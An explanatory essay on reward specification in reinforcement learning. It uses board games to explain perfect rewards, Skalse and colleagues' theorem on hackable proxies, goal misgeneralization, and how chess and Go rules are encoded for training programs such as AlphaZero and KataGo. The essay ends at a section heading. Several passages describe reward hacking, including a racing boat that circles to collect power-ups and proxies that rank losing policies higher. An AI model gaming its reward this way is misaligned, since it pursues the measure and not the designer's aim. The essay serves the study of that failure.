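# Why the result of a board game is a perfect reward, and how to tell whether another task has one

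## What a perfect reward specification is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The designer decides what earns reward. This is often the hardest part of the work, because a program can increase a badly chosen reward without doing anything the designer wanted. Board games are the usual exception. In chess, Go or backgammon, the designer can base the reward on the result of the game, which covers everything that matters to a designer who wants a program that wins. The reward and the rules for giving it together form a specification, a statement of what the designer wants. In these games the specification can be perfect, in an exactly defined sense.

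### Reward, policy and return in tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe illustrates the basic terms. Two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid. The first to get three marks in a line wins, and a full grid with no line is a draw. Suppose a program plays one side. The arrangement of marks before each of its turns is the state, and its choice of an empty square is the action. The opponent's reply is part of the environment, which is everything outside the program. A policy is the program's rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same square in the same position, while a stochastic policy gives each empty square a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities.

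A game ends in a terminal state, a position where play is over under the rules. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the natural rewards for checkers or chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. These rewards, which also suit tic-tac-toe, are called outcome rewards because they depend only on the final result.

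The return is the sum of the rewards over one game, which here equals the final reward. The same policy can win one game and lose the next, because the opponent varies its replies or because the policy itself uses chance. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, the average over all the games that might happen. With the rewards above, the expected return J(π) of a policy π is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. A policy that wins 60% of its games against some opponent, draws 25% and loses 15% has an expected return of 0.45. The figure would be lower against a stronger opponent, so it depends on both the policy and the opponent.

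### What to achieve, not how

Sutton and Barto write that the reward should specify what a program is to achieve, and that knowledge about how to achieve it belongs elsewhere. A designer following this advice would not give a tic-tac-toe program a reward of 0.3 for taking the centre, even though beginners soon hear that it is the best square. In Sutton and Barto's own example, a chess program should earn reward for winning, but not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board. A program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

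In tic-tac-toe, a policy that takes the centre and draws every game gets an average reward of 0.3 per game. A policy that never takes the centre, wins one game in five and draws the rest is the better player, but it averages only 0.2.

There is one safe way to add hints to a reward. The designer picks a function φ that gives every state a number, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where γ sets how much less later rewards count. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) relies on a 1999 theorem that "shaping" rewards of this form do not change which policy is best. For tic-tac-toe, take γ = 1 and let φ be 0.3 while the program holds the centre and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the game. Taking the centre then adds 0.3 to the reward, and if the program holds the centre, the last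 move of the game subtracts 0.3. The hint comes early, when it can speed up learning, but adds nothing to any policy's return over a whole game.

### The formal definition

Let J_R(π) be the expected return of a policy under the reward, and J_A(π) its value under the designer's actual aim. The reward is a perfect specification if, for every two policies π and π′,

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) exactly when J_A(π) > J_A(π′).

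A reward specification is perfect if it ranks policies exactly as the aim does, including ties. Only the ranking of policies matters, so a reward of 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss is as good as +1, 0 and −1.

The reward and the aim must agree about every pair of policies, including bad ones, because training is not guaranteed to find the best policy. If it were, agreement on that policy would be enough. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out that learning methods often settle on policies well short of the best, and that a later improvement in the method can change behaviour suddenly. They therefore assume nothing about which policies training passes through, and ask whether any change of policy that increases the reward could give the designer less of what they want.

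The definition also assumes that numbers can express the aim. Sutton and Barto state this as the "reward hypothesis", that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among its three dogmas, and it fails in some small cases when rewards depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. These can be ranked from worst to best in 24 ways, but only 12 of those rankings come from any reward of that kind. A designer whose aim was one of the other 12 would have no perfect specification. Winning at tic-tac-toe avoids this problem because the final position shows who won, and the reward can be given for that position.

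### Why almost every proxy falls short

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer rewards in place of the thing wanted. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy that misses some of the differences between policies that matter to the designer will nearly always rank some other policies in the wrong order. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that π′ scores higher than π under the first reward and lower under the second. They call a reward *trivial* if all policies score the same under it. Their theorem is that if two rewards are not hackable over the set of all stochastic policies, then either they rank every pair of policies identically or at least one of them is trivial. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.) A useful proxy that is not hackable must therefore rank all policies as the designer would, which makes it a perfect specification.

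The theorem has conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and every state is reachable.
- The environment is the same for both rewards. In a game this includes the opponent's way of playing.
- Each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the state that follows, and not on the earlier history.
- The set of policies includes every way of choosing by chance, or at least contains a region with some volume, so that one can adjust all the probabilities slightly in any direction and stay inside it.

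The last condition holds even for some narrow sets of policies. The set of policies that come within a small margin of the best possible score has volume, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies if we consider only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

Tic-tac-toe can show how the failure happens. Suppose the program moves first, and after its opening move both it and its opponent play in a fixed way. Opening in the centre leads to a win, opening in a corner to a draw, and opening on an edge to a loss. The designer values these results at +1, 0 and −1, but simplifies them to a proxy that gives 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss.

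| Policy | Wins | Draws | Losses | Value under the aim | Value under the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always centre | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Always corner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always edge | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 | 0 |
| Centre one game in four, otherwise edge | 25% | 0% | 75% | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The first three policies are deterministic, and the proxy ranks none of them in the wrong order, though it gives a draw and a loss the same score. The fourth policy involves chance, and the proxy wrongly scores a player who loses three games in four above a player who never loses.

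The fourth policy comes from the proof, which considers all mixtures of the best policy and the worst, here "always centre" and "always edge". Under the aim, a guaranteed draw is worth the same as an even mixture. Under the proxy, it is worth the same as the worst policy alone. Any mixture between those two points beats the draw under the proxy but loses to it under the aim. The fourth policy is the midpoint, which chooses "always centre" with probability one quarter. To avoid such disagreements, each policy must be worth the same as a single mixture under both rewards, and then both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

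This version of the argument covers programs that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. For policies that look only at the current state, Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument. Expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times the number of times the pair is expected to occur (with later occurrences counting for less if there is discounting). If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are these expected numbers, each reward becomes a straight slope across the plot. When two rewards slope in different directions, there is always a step that raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other.

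A finite list of policies leaves more room for a proxy that never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom reverses no pair of deterministic policies. A proxy that counts only the attic does reverse a pair, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot may choose rooms at random, the first proxy also reverses a pair. Cleaning the attic every day scores 1 under both the proxy and the owner's values, whereas cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 by the owner's values. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list in which at least two policies behave differently, some non-trivial proxy reverses no pair yet does not rank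 the policies exactly as the true reward does. Such a proxy need not be a simplification, because it may separate policies that the true reward ties. Some rewards have no non-trivial simplification even over the deterministic policies alone. In a later summary of the work, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse judged the result for finite lists unlikely to help much in practice, since it rests on altering the original reward very slightly.

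The theorem concerns whether a reversal is possible, and training may never encounter one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts policies that score badly under the proxy but very well by the true measure. A learner is unlikely to find such policies, just as a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that hackability doesn't measure how bad the trained policy will be.

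Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) think this standard is clearly too restrictive and offer a weaker one in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a version in which hacking occurs when the best policy under the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The win-only proxy passes this test against the obliging opponent in the table, because "always centre" is best by both measures. Against a tougher opponent, the only options might be a certain draw or a gamble that wins a quarter of the time and loses otherwise. If the reference policy takes the draw nine times in ten, its true value is −0.05. The best policy under the proxy gambles every time, for a true value of −0.5, so the weaker definition also counts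 this as hacking.

So for most tasks the strict standard can't be met, and it is sensible to ask for the weaker one. Games are different because a designer can meet the strict standard without finding a clever proxy.

### Why the result of a game is no proxy for winning

An exam is a proxy for knowledge that exists independently of the exam, so a pupil can pass without having that knowledge. Winning at chess, however, doesn't exist apart from the rules that define it. John Searle's *Constitutive Rules* (Argumenta, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of rule. Regulative rules govern activities that could exist without them, as the rule to drive on the right governs driving. Constitutive rules create the activity they govern. They usually have the form "x counts as y in context c", and one rule can build on another: a king under attack with no legal escape counts as checkmate, and checkmate counts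 as a win. Searle adds that facts of this kind are objective even though they depend on human agreement. It is a fact, rather than an opinion, that a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill, and the same is true of the result of a finished game.

If winning at tic-tac-toe means getting three marks in a line through legal play, then a reward given for exactly that measures winning directly. The reward and the aim are the same function of the final position, so the two orderings in the formal definition are identical. This holds against every opponent, whereas two different rewards might agree in one environment and disagree in another.

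The words "by legal play" matter because reaching a winning position by cheating does not count as a win. *The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) distinguishes two goals that a player has. The pre-lusory goal (from the Latin *ludus*, game) is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning any game, such as crossing the finish line first. The lusory goal is to win, which requires reaching that state by permitted means. A runner who cuts across the infield can achieve the first goal but not the second. Code that checks for three marks in a line, but not whether they were placed legally, rewards the pre-lusory goal, which is only a proxy for winning.

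In *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, García-Carpintero objects to the idea, which he traces to Searle and Suits, that a player who breaks a constitutive rule has stopped playing the game. The baseball pitcher Gaylord Perry threw illegal pitches throughout his career and was surely playing baseball. In chess, under one American rule that García-Carpintero cites, an illegal move stands if nobody notices it until each player has made ten more. He seems right about human games. Since the recorded result of a human game can depend on an illegal move, the designer has to decide how to treat such moves, unless the software offers the program only legal ones.

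*Illusory checkmates* (2022), an article in *Synthese*, argues that chess has no pre-lusory goal, because nobody can know before play that any checkmate position is achievable. This objection matters for Suits's definition of a game but hardly at all for a reward, which needs only a test that detects checkmate when it occurs.

A third case shows that a reward is perfect only relative to an aim. The philosopher Hubert Schwyzer imagined a country where a priest enacts chess once a year, by the usual rules, to learn the will of the gods. If white mates black, the crops will flourish. Lorini and Żełaniec, the editors of the Argumenta issue, retell the story to show that the rules of chess alone do not contain the idea of victory. The rules determine who has mated whom, but people have to bring the aim of winning. The result of the game is a perfect reward for that aim, but only a proxy for a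 designer who wants a patient chess tutor or a pleasant opponent. Skalse and colleagues make the point more broadly by showing that the reward for any narrow task is hackable when judged against everything people value.

### Four features that make it work

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) defines a game, for artificial intelligence purposes, as a formal system of rules with a variable, quantifiable outcome. Different outcomes have different values, and an agent's actions can affect the outcome. Board games also have four features that allow a program to train on them.

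A board game has a decidable result, meaning that a mechanical procedure can take any position and determine whether the game is over and who won. It also has a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the present state and an action. The simulator can be exact, because it only has to simulate the rules, and fast enough to run millions of times. The set of legal moves is closed, which keeps a player from winning by a means that nobody thought to forbid. A program can also learn the game through self-play, training on games against current or earlier copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to learn chess and Go.

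The decidable result and the closed set of moves mainly affect whether the reward matches the aim. Self-play affects whether a program can learn from that reward. The simulator affects both, because an inexact one rewards success at a slightly different game and a slow one gives the program too little practice.

### Stating the aim and learning to achieve it

A perfect specification does not guarantee that a program trained on it will learn the task. Sutton and Barto observe that a learner may know everything about how its environment works and still face a difficult problem, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it. A beginner program that plays chess only against an expert loses every game and gets a reward of −1 each time. The reward is correct, but because it is the same for every game, the program can't use it to tell its better losing attempts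 from its worse ones.

A program can also learn the wrong goal while earning full reward in training. Suppose a tic-tac-toe program trains against an opponent who never blocks the top row. It learns to fill that row and wins every game. Against a new opponent who blocks the row, it keeps trying to fill it and loses. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a policy pursues a coherent goal that earned reward in training but earns little of the true reward elsewhere. The reward was correct, since the program did win every game it was rewarded for, but the training games were too narrow to distinguish winning from filling the top row.

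One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to score the bad behaviour with the reward. If the score is high, the specification is at fault, and more training would only reinforce the behaviour. Skalse and colleagues' paper describes such a case, in which a racing boat circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. If the score is low, the specification correctly rates the behaviour as bad and the learning is at fault, so more practice, other opponents or a better algorithm may help.

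The check can miss an error in the reward that slows learning without making bad behaviour look best. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a proxy reward that scores a bad output above the learner's current average but below the best output. The best output still scores highest, but the learner can stall near the bad one before reaching it. This looks like a weak algorithm, but the cause is the reward. When the reward is the outcome of a correctly coded game, a designer can rule out that cause and look for the problem in the training.

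## Deciding from the rules when a game is over and who won

The result of a game is a perfect reward only if the code computes it correctly. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few lines of code. Chess and Go are harder because their rulebooks are meant for human players, and some rules depend on a player's claim, an agreement between the players or a referee's judgement. A designer has to turn the whole rulebook into a procedure with four steps: define the state, list the legal moves, list every way the game can end, and compute the winner for each ending.

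### What the state has to include

A photograph of a chessboard leaves out several things that the rules depend on. It doesn't show whose turn it is, or whether a king or rook has already moved, which rules out castling (a joint move of the two). It also doesn't show whether a pawn has just advanced two squares, which exposes it for one turn to a special capture called *en passant*. Two of the rules for draws also depend on earlier play, one on how often a position has occurred and the other on the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move.

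The state should include everything the rules use to decide the result. Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires that rewards not depend on history outside the state, and a draw by repetition meets this condition only if the state includes the earlier positions. The program can keep the list of positions short by emptying it after every capture or pawn move, because these moves can't be undone and no position from before them can recur.

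A program must also compare positions correctly. *Article 9* of the Laws of Chess, published by the international chess federation, FIDE, treats two positions as the same only if the same player is to move, the same kinds of piece stand on the same squares, and all the possible moves are the same. A program that compared only the pieces would confuse a position in which White may still castle with one that has the same arrangement but in which White may not, and would declare some draws too early.

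AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same algorithm. In chess, its neural network receives the last eight positions, the colour to move, the castling rights, the repetition count, the number of moves without progress and the total number of moves (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The input has no separate entry for en passant, but the previous position shows whether a pawn has just advanced two squares.

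In Chinese chess, or xiangqi, a repeated position can be a win, a loss or a draw, depending on which player was giving check or chasing a piece, so even a full list of earlier positions is not enough to decide the result. The program in *Complete Implementation of WXF Chinese Chess Rules* (2024) therefore labels each position as check, chase or idle and stores the set of pieces being chased. When a position recurs, the program works back through the labels, rates each player's violation and returns the result.

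### Legal moves, checkmate and stalemate

The current Laws of Chess, which FIDE (2022) approved for use from January 2023, define a legal move as one that follows the rules for the piece and doesn't leave the mover's king under attack. A program can generate every move that follows the rules for the pieces, try each one on a copy of the board, and discard those that leave the mover's king under attack.

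Under the Laws, a piece that cannot move because it is shielding its own king still attacks the squares it could otherwise reach, so the enemy king may not move onto them. A programmer could easily get this wrong by checking only the shielding piece's legal moves, which would let the enemy king move there. Such code could also loop forever, because it would need each side's legal moves to work out the other's.

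The game ends when the list of legal moves is empty. If an enemy piece is attacking the king of the player to move, the position is checkmate and that player loses. Otherwise, it is stalemate and the game is a draw.

The list of legal moves also makes penalties for illegal moves unnecessary. In a tournament, a player's first illegal move earns the opponent two extra minutes, and the second usually loses the game. A program that picks its moves from the list can't make an illegal one. Silver and colleagues ensure this in AlphaZero by setting the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescaling the probabilities of the legal moves.

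### Which chess endings need a claim

FIDE divides the Laws of Chess into Basic Rules of Play and Competitive Rules of Play. The basic part covers how the pieces move and five ways to finish a game. If a designer coded only that part, two programs could move their knights out and back forever, because the rules on repetition and on moves without progress are in the competitive part, along with provisions about clocks and scoresheets.

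| Ending | Result | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate | The player to move loses | At once |
| Stalemate | Draw | At once |
| Dead position: no series of legal moves leads to checkmate of either king | Draw | At once |
| Same position for the third time | Draw | When a player claims it |
| Same position for the fifth time | Draw | At once |
| 50 moves by each player without a capture or pawn move | Draw | When a player claims it |
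| 75 moves by each player without a capture or pawn move | Draw | At once, unless the last move gave checkmate |
| Resignation | The player who resigns loses, or draws if the opponent could never give checkmate | When the player declares it |
| Agreement | Draw | When both players agree |
| Time runs out | The player out of time loses, or draws if the opponent could never give checkmate | When the arbiter sees it or a player validly claims it |

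A designer can make claiming a draw one of the program's actions, or can end the game as soon as a claim becomes possible. AlphaZero's version of chess uses the second, simpler rule, with an automatic draw at the third repetition and after 50 moves without progress. This changes the result only when a losing player would have overlooked the claim. Either player can claim a repetition, one just before making the move that completes it and the other just after, so a losing player who notices the chance will take it. If neither player is losing, the game is level anyway.

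A program has to test for checkmate before it tests for a draw by move count. A single move can give checkmate and also be the 75th without a capture or pawn move, and FIDE's rules give checkmate precedence. A program that declares the draw at 50 moves should use the same order. It can usually leave out draws by agreement, because two players who both want a draw can reach one by repeating moves.

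FIDE acknowledges in the preface to its Laws of Chess that they cannot cover every situation, and it leaves the gaps to the arbiter. Most of the articles that call for an arbiter's judgement concern clocks and disturbed pieces, which a simulator doesn't have. The Laws also sometimes change, so a designer should note which edition the code follows. FIDE's Council sent a draft of new Laws to a working group in August 2026, and the General Assembly's decisions in September included no new text (FIDE, 2026).

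### Dead positions

The rule on dead positions is exact, but applying it can take a lot of computation. The program has to show that no series of legal moves leads to checkmate, even if the players help each other. This is easy when only the two kings remain, but it can be hard when locked pawns divide the board.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* that deciding whether checkmate is still possible on an n×n board is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can solve the problem with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved this way. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case.

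The proof builds chess positions that encode a puzzle called Subway Shuffle, in which tokens move along coloured tracks. Lines of white bishops, hemmed in by pieces that can't move, serve as the tracks. Black can only move a trapped bishop back and forth, and White can give checkmate only by solving the puzzle. A fast test for dead positions would therefore also solve Subway Shuffle quickly, and Subway Shuffle is PSPACE-complete. Brunner and colleagues remark that telling whether a game of chess is already a draw is just as hard.

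That result describes how the difficulty grows with the board, and an ordinary board has only 64 squares. Ambrona (2022), in *A Practical Algorithm for Chess Unwinnability*, presented a method fast enough for everyday use. The documentation of CHA-Solver's *chasolver 3.0.0*, which implements it, gives an average of 33 microseconds per position and a worst case of 930 milliseconds, measured on 10 million online games that ended because a player ran out of time. The 2022 paper described the method as complete, but according to the newer documentation, the program has resolved every known legal position without a proof that it always will.

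Chess servers have long applied only a rough version of the test. In one game on Lichess, White ran out of time and lost, but the game should have been a draw because a locked wall of pawns meant that Black could never have given checkmate. The position was not dead, since White could still have checkmated Black with Black's help. Ambrona's *D3-Chess* reports 184,936 such errors in more than 7.3 billion Lichess games, or about one game in 40,000.

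A designer who trains a program without a clock can leave out the test for dead positions and still get every result right. Nobody can win from a dead position, so if play continues, the game must end in a draw by stalemate, repetition or the move count. The only drawback is the time spent on pointless moves. The test is needed if players can resign or run out of time, because a player could then lose a game that was already a draw.

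### Living and dead stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. A group with no empty point beside it comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe, because the opponent can never fill both. A group that its owner cannot save is called dead, even while it is still on the board.

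Good Go players rarely capture dead stones. When neither player sees anything left to gain, both pass, agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count the score. Under Japanese rules, players score the empty points their stones surround, plus one point for each enemy stone captured or removed as dead. To capture a dead stone, a player has to place stones in their own territory, and loses a point for each one. The players therefore can't just play on until the dead stones are gone, so the rules need another way to determine which stones are dead.

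People can see this easily but struggle to write rules for it. *Major Defects in the Japanese Rules* describes how the Nihon Kiin, Japan's main Go association, tried to do so in its first official code, in 1949. The code relied on special rulings, including one that declared a corner shape called "bent four" dead whatever else was on the board, and another that dealt with a shape called "three points without capturing". Go has far too many positions for such precedents to cover. The critique also lists more basic faults, including rulings that have no logical explanation, no clear procedure for ending a game, and rules of play mixed up with rules for conducting a match.

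*Efforts at Formulating the Japanese Rules* traces the 1949 code to disputes in professional games in 1928 and 1948 over ko, a situation in which the players could take turns recapturing a single stone forever if no rule prevented it. A reform committee set up in 1962 produced several drafts, but the Nihon Kiin adopted none of them. New rules in 1989 replaced most of the precedents with a general principle. Under this principle, when the players analyse life and death after the game, they assume that nobody may retake a ko without first passing and naming that ko. This separates each life-and-death question from the rest of the board and gives the same results as the old precedents.

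Someone still has to carry out the analysis. In the 2017 forum thread *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, lightvector, who wrote the Go program KataGo, raised this problem. Robert Jasiek replied that Japanese-style rules demand perfect play in the imagined continuation, that any position might need scoring, and that perfect play is too complex to work out in most positions. If he is right, a designer would already need a perfect Go player to compute the reward used in training.

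Chinese rules come closer to what a program needs, but *Go Tournament Rules of the Computer Olympiad* (van der Werf and Kato, 2010) calls them slightly ambiguous and rewords them for programs. After two passes, each program lists the stones it considers removable. If the lists differ, the programs can resume play up to three times, and after that the tournament director decides. A director can handle the occasional dispute at a tournament, but could not keep up with the training of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million games in about three days, or roughly 19 every second.

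### The Tromp–Taylor rules

John Tromp and Bill Taylor wrote a set of rules that never mentions life or death. Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, need ten rules, which amount to the following:

1. Black and White play on a square grid of 19 by 19 points.
2. Every point is black, white or empty.
3. A point reaches another colour if a path of horizontally or vertically adjacent points, all sharing the first point's colour, connects it to a point of that other colour.
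4. Clearing a colour means emptying every point of that colour that does not reach empty.
5. The grid starts empty, Black goes first, and the players take alternate turns.
6. On each turn a player passes or makes a move, and no move may recreate an earlier colouring of the grid.
7. To move, a player gives an empty point the player's own colour, then clears the opponent's colour, then clears the player's own.
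8. Two passes in a row end the game.
9. Each player scores one for every point of the player's colour and one for every empty point that reaches only that colour.
10. The higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie.

Rules 4 and 7 produce captures, since a group that touches no empty point does not reach empty. They also allow suicide, a move that removes the player's own stones. Rule 9 is easy to compute. The program starts from an empty point, spreads to all the empty points connected to it, and notes which colours border that region. If only one colour does, the player of that colour gets the whole region.

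Rule 6, known as superko, forbids any move that repeats an earlier colouring of the grid. This guarantees that every game ends, because a grid of 361 points has at most 3³⁶¹ colourings, about 10¹⁷². The rule also makes the game's history part of its state, because the stones on the board don't show which moves would repeat an earlier colouring.

The ten rules are meant for computers and theorists. Tromp and Taylor add comments for human players. One describes komi, extra points for White that the players agree on beforehand. The comments also allow the usual shortcut of removing dead stones by agreement. After two passes in a row, the players may agree on which points to empty. If they don't agree, the game ends after four passes in a row, with the board left as it is.

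### A dead stone on a 5×5 board

A small example shows how much the shortcut matters. Black (X) has filled column c, White (O) has filled column d, and one white stone is at a3. There is no komi.

```
    a b c d e
5   . . X O .
4   . . X O .
3   O . X O .
2   . . X O .
1   . . X O .
```

White cannot save the stone at a3, because Black can stop it from making two eyes. If the players agree that it is dead, they remove it. Black then has 5 stones and surrounds all 10 points of columns a and b, for a total of 15. White has 5 stones and the 5 points of column e, for a total of 10, so Black wins.

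Suppose instead that both players pass and a program applies the Tromp–Taylor score immediately. The nine empty points in columns a and b are all connected, and they now reach both Black's wall and the white stone, so they count for neither player. Black scores only the 5 stones in column c. White scores 6 stones and the 5 points in column e, and wins 11 to 5.

Black could have avoided this by capturing the stone before passing. If Black plays a2, a4 and b3 while White passes, the stone comes off the board. Black then has 8 stones and 7 surrounded points, which again makes 15. Area scoring counts stones and surrounded points as one each, so a capturing move that turns a surrounded point into a stone doesn't change the score. lightvector calls this the critical factor in training under area scoring. A program can therefore capture every dead stone before the game ends without changing the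 result.

Under Japanese scoring, the same three moves lower Black's score. If the players agree that the stone is dead, Black gets 10 points of territory and one for the stone, and White gets 5, so Black wins 11 to 5. If Black has to play the three moves to capture it, Black's score drops to 8. Black still wins, but three points would decide many closer games.

The Tromp–Taylor result of 11 to 5 is therefore correct under those rules, which make Black's pass a mistake, but wrong for games in which the players agree on which stones are dead. An opponent can exploit this difference, and one program later beat KataGo by inducing it to pass too early.

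### Training under one set of rules and playing under another

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used Tromp–Taylor scoring in AlphaGo Zero's self-play training and search, but scored all tournament and evaluation games under Chinese rules. They chose Tromp–Taylor scoring because Chinese, Japanese and Korean scores are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. A program that starts by playing at random will often stop in such positions.

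The switch carries little risk, because Chinese rules also use area scoring. Capturing dead stones does not lower a player's score under either set of rules, so habits learned in training remain good. The rules still differ in rare positions, for example over repetition. KataGo (2021) notes that Chinese tournaments normally apply a simple ko rule, even though the written rules appear to specify superko.

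Switching to Japanese scoring is riskier, since the two methods can differ by a point and many games end with a margin of half a point. lightvector recalled that the program Deep Zen had trouble in close games under Japanese rules because it was trained with area scoring. Bill Spight, another contributor to the thread, recalled that the cause was a mismatch in komi. In both accounts, the program was trained under slightly different rules from the ones it played under.

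### KataGo's version of the Japanese rules

Some programs don't need rules that a computer can score. In a later thread, *The most convenient computer territory scoring rules*, iopq asked which rules to use for training a network on Japanese-style scores. lightvector answered that a program learning only from human games might not need a rigorous set, since the records already include correct results. A program that learns by self-play has no such records, so it needs rules that a computer can score.

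lightvector's first idea, in 2017, was to charge a player one point for every move until both had passed, and then let them capture dead stones for free. Jasiek objected that this would lead to fights over who passes first. KataGo's published rules use a more elaborate scheme. After two passes end the main part of the game, play continues through two cleanup phases:

- In the first, the ko rules change to imitate the Japanese way of judging life and death, and the players can protect any group that the change has put at risk.
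- In the second, each player also receives one point for every move, which makes up for the territory that the move fills.

In the 5×5 example, Black's three capturing moves would lose three points and earn three back, restoring the Japanese score of 11 to 5. Making the two changes at separate times removes the incentive a player might otherwise have to delay passing in order to make a protective move when it earned a point.

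The rules also settle endings that people leave to a referee. In some positions the players can repeat a long cycle of captures, and an official may then declare that the game has no result. KataGo's rules end the game with "no result" when a position occurs for the third time without a pass in between. The designer then has to decide what reward to give for a game without a result.

These rules only approximate the Japanese rules. They give the same result in most positions if both players try to maximise their scores, but they count "three points without capturing" as three points, while the modern Japanese rules give at most two. The first version also gave the wrong result in a basic position known as double ko death, an error that lightvector corrected around the start of 2021. Networks trained under the old rules could still misjudge such positions, so a user needs both the new software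 and a newer network.

### Stopping a game early

Even with exact rules, a game can run impractically long. In Go, the superko rule guarantees only that a game will eventually end. Silver and colleagues therefore stopped AlphaGo Zero's games after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and scored the final position. AlphaZero's chess and shogi games were declared draws if they exceeded a limit based on typical game length, while its overlong Go games were scored under Tromp–Taylor rules.

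A move limit changes the game slightly. In chess, a losing player can try to hold out for a draw until the limit is reached. The number of moves played therefore becomes part of the state, and AlphaZero's network receives it as an input in chess and shogi. In Go, a move limit can cause the same error as an early pass, because the game may end with dead stones still on the board. A high limit makes both problems rare.

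Resignation saves time, but it replaces the result with a prediction. AlphaGo Zero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold. If it would have won by playing on, training recorded the wrong winner. To measure how often this happened, Silver and colleagues switched resignation off in 10% of self-play games, or about 2,500 of the 25,000 in each round of training, and played them to the end. The system then set the threshold automatically to keep the share of wrongly resigned games below 5%. Playing these games out also meant the program could learn to win from positions where it would otherwise have resigned.

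KataGo has an option that ends some games early without predicting the result. It looks for groups that the opponent could not capture even with any number of moves in a row, and for territory that those groups enclose. Once these cover every point on the board, neither player can improve their score, so the game can stop with its exact result.

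## Choosing what each result is worth

The rules determine who won a game, but they often don't say how much better a win is than a draw, or a large win than a narrow one, so the designer has to assign a number to each result. These numbers matter whenever a program must choose between a safe course and a risky one.

### The price of a draw

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the same scale as in the tic-tac-toe example, with a final reward z of +1, 0 or −1. For each position s, AlphaZero's neural network also produces a number v, which estimates the expected result:

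v ≈ E[z | s]

The right-hand side is the expected return from s. Training brings v close to it by reducing the squared error (z − v)². Suppose games from a position end in a win 50% of the time, a draw 30% and a loss 20%. The average squared error is then 0.5(1 − v)² + 0.3v² + 0.2(1 + v)², which simplifies to v² − 0.6v + 0.7. This is smallest at v = 0.3, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The earlier AlphaGo Zero estimated only the probability of winning, because its games of Go had no draws.

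An average doesn't show how the results are spread. On AlphaZero's scale, a guaranteed draw and an even chance of winning or losing both have an expected value of 0, so they count as equally good. Football leagues commonly award 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. On that scale the draw is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 1.5.

More generally, let a win, a draw and a loss be worth W, D and L. A gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise loses is worth pW + (1 − p)L, which is better than a certain draw when

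p > (D − L) / (W − L).

The threshold is one half on AlphaZero's scale and one third on the football scale.

The choice can matter a great deal in chess, where strong programs often draw. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 times and drew the other 839. AlphaZero averaged 0.149 per game on its own scale (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and 1.30 on the football scale (3, 1 and 0). If riskier play had turned the draws into equal numbers of wins and losses, the first average would have stayed the same and the second would have risen to 1.72.

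A designer who wants a program to do well in a league that gives three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss should use that scale, but it makes self-play no longer zero-sum. The two players' points add up to three when someone wins and only two when they draw. Two copies of a program could therefore average 1.5 points each by taking turns to lose, compared with one point each from drawing. If both players use the same scale, their rewards always add up to the same total only when a draw is worth exactly halfway between a win and a loss.

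### Double and triple wins in backgammon

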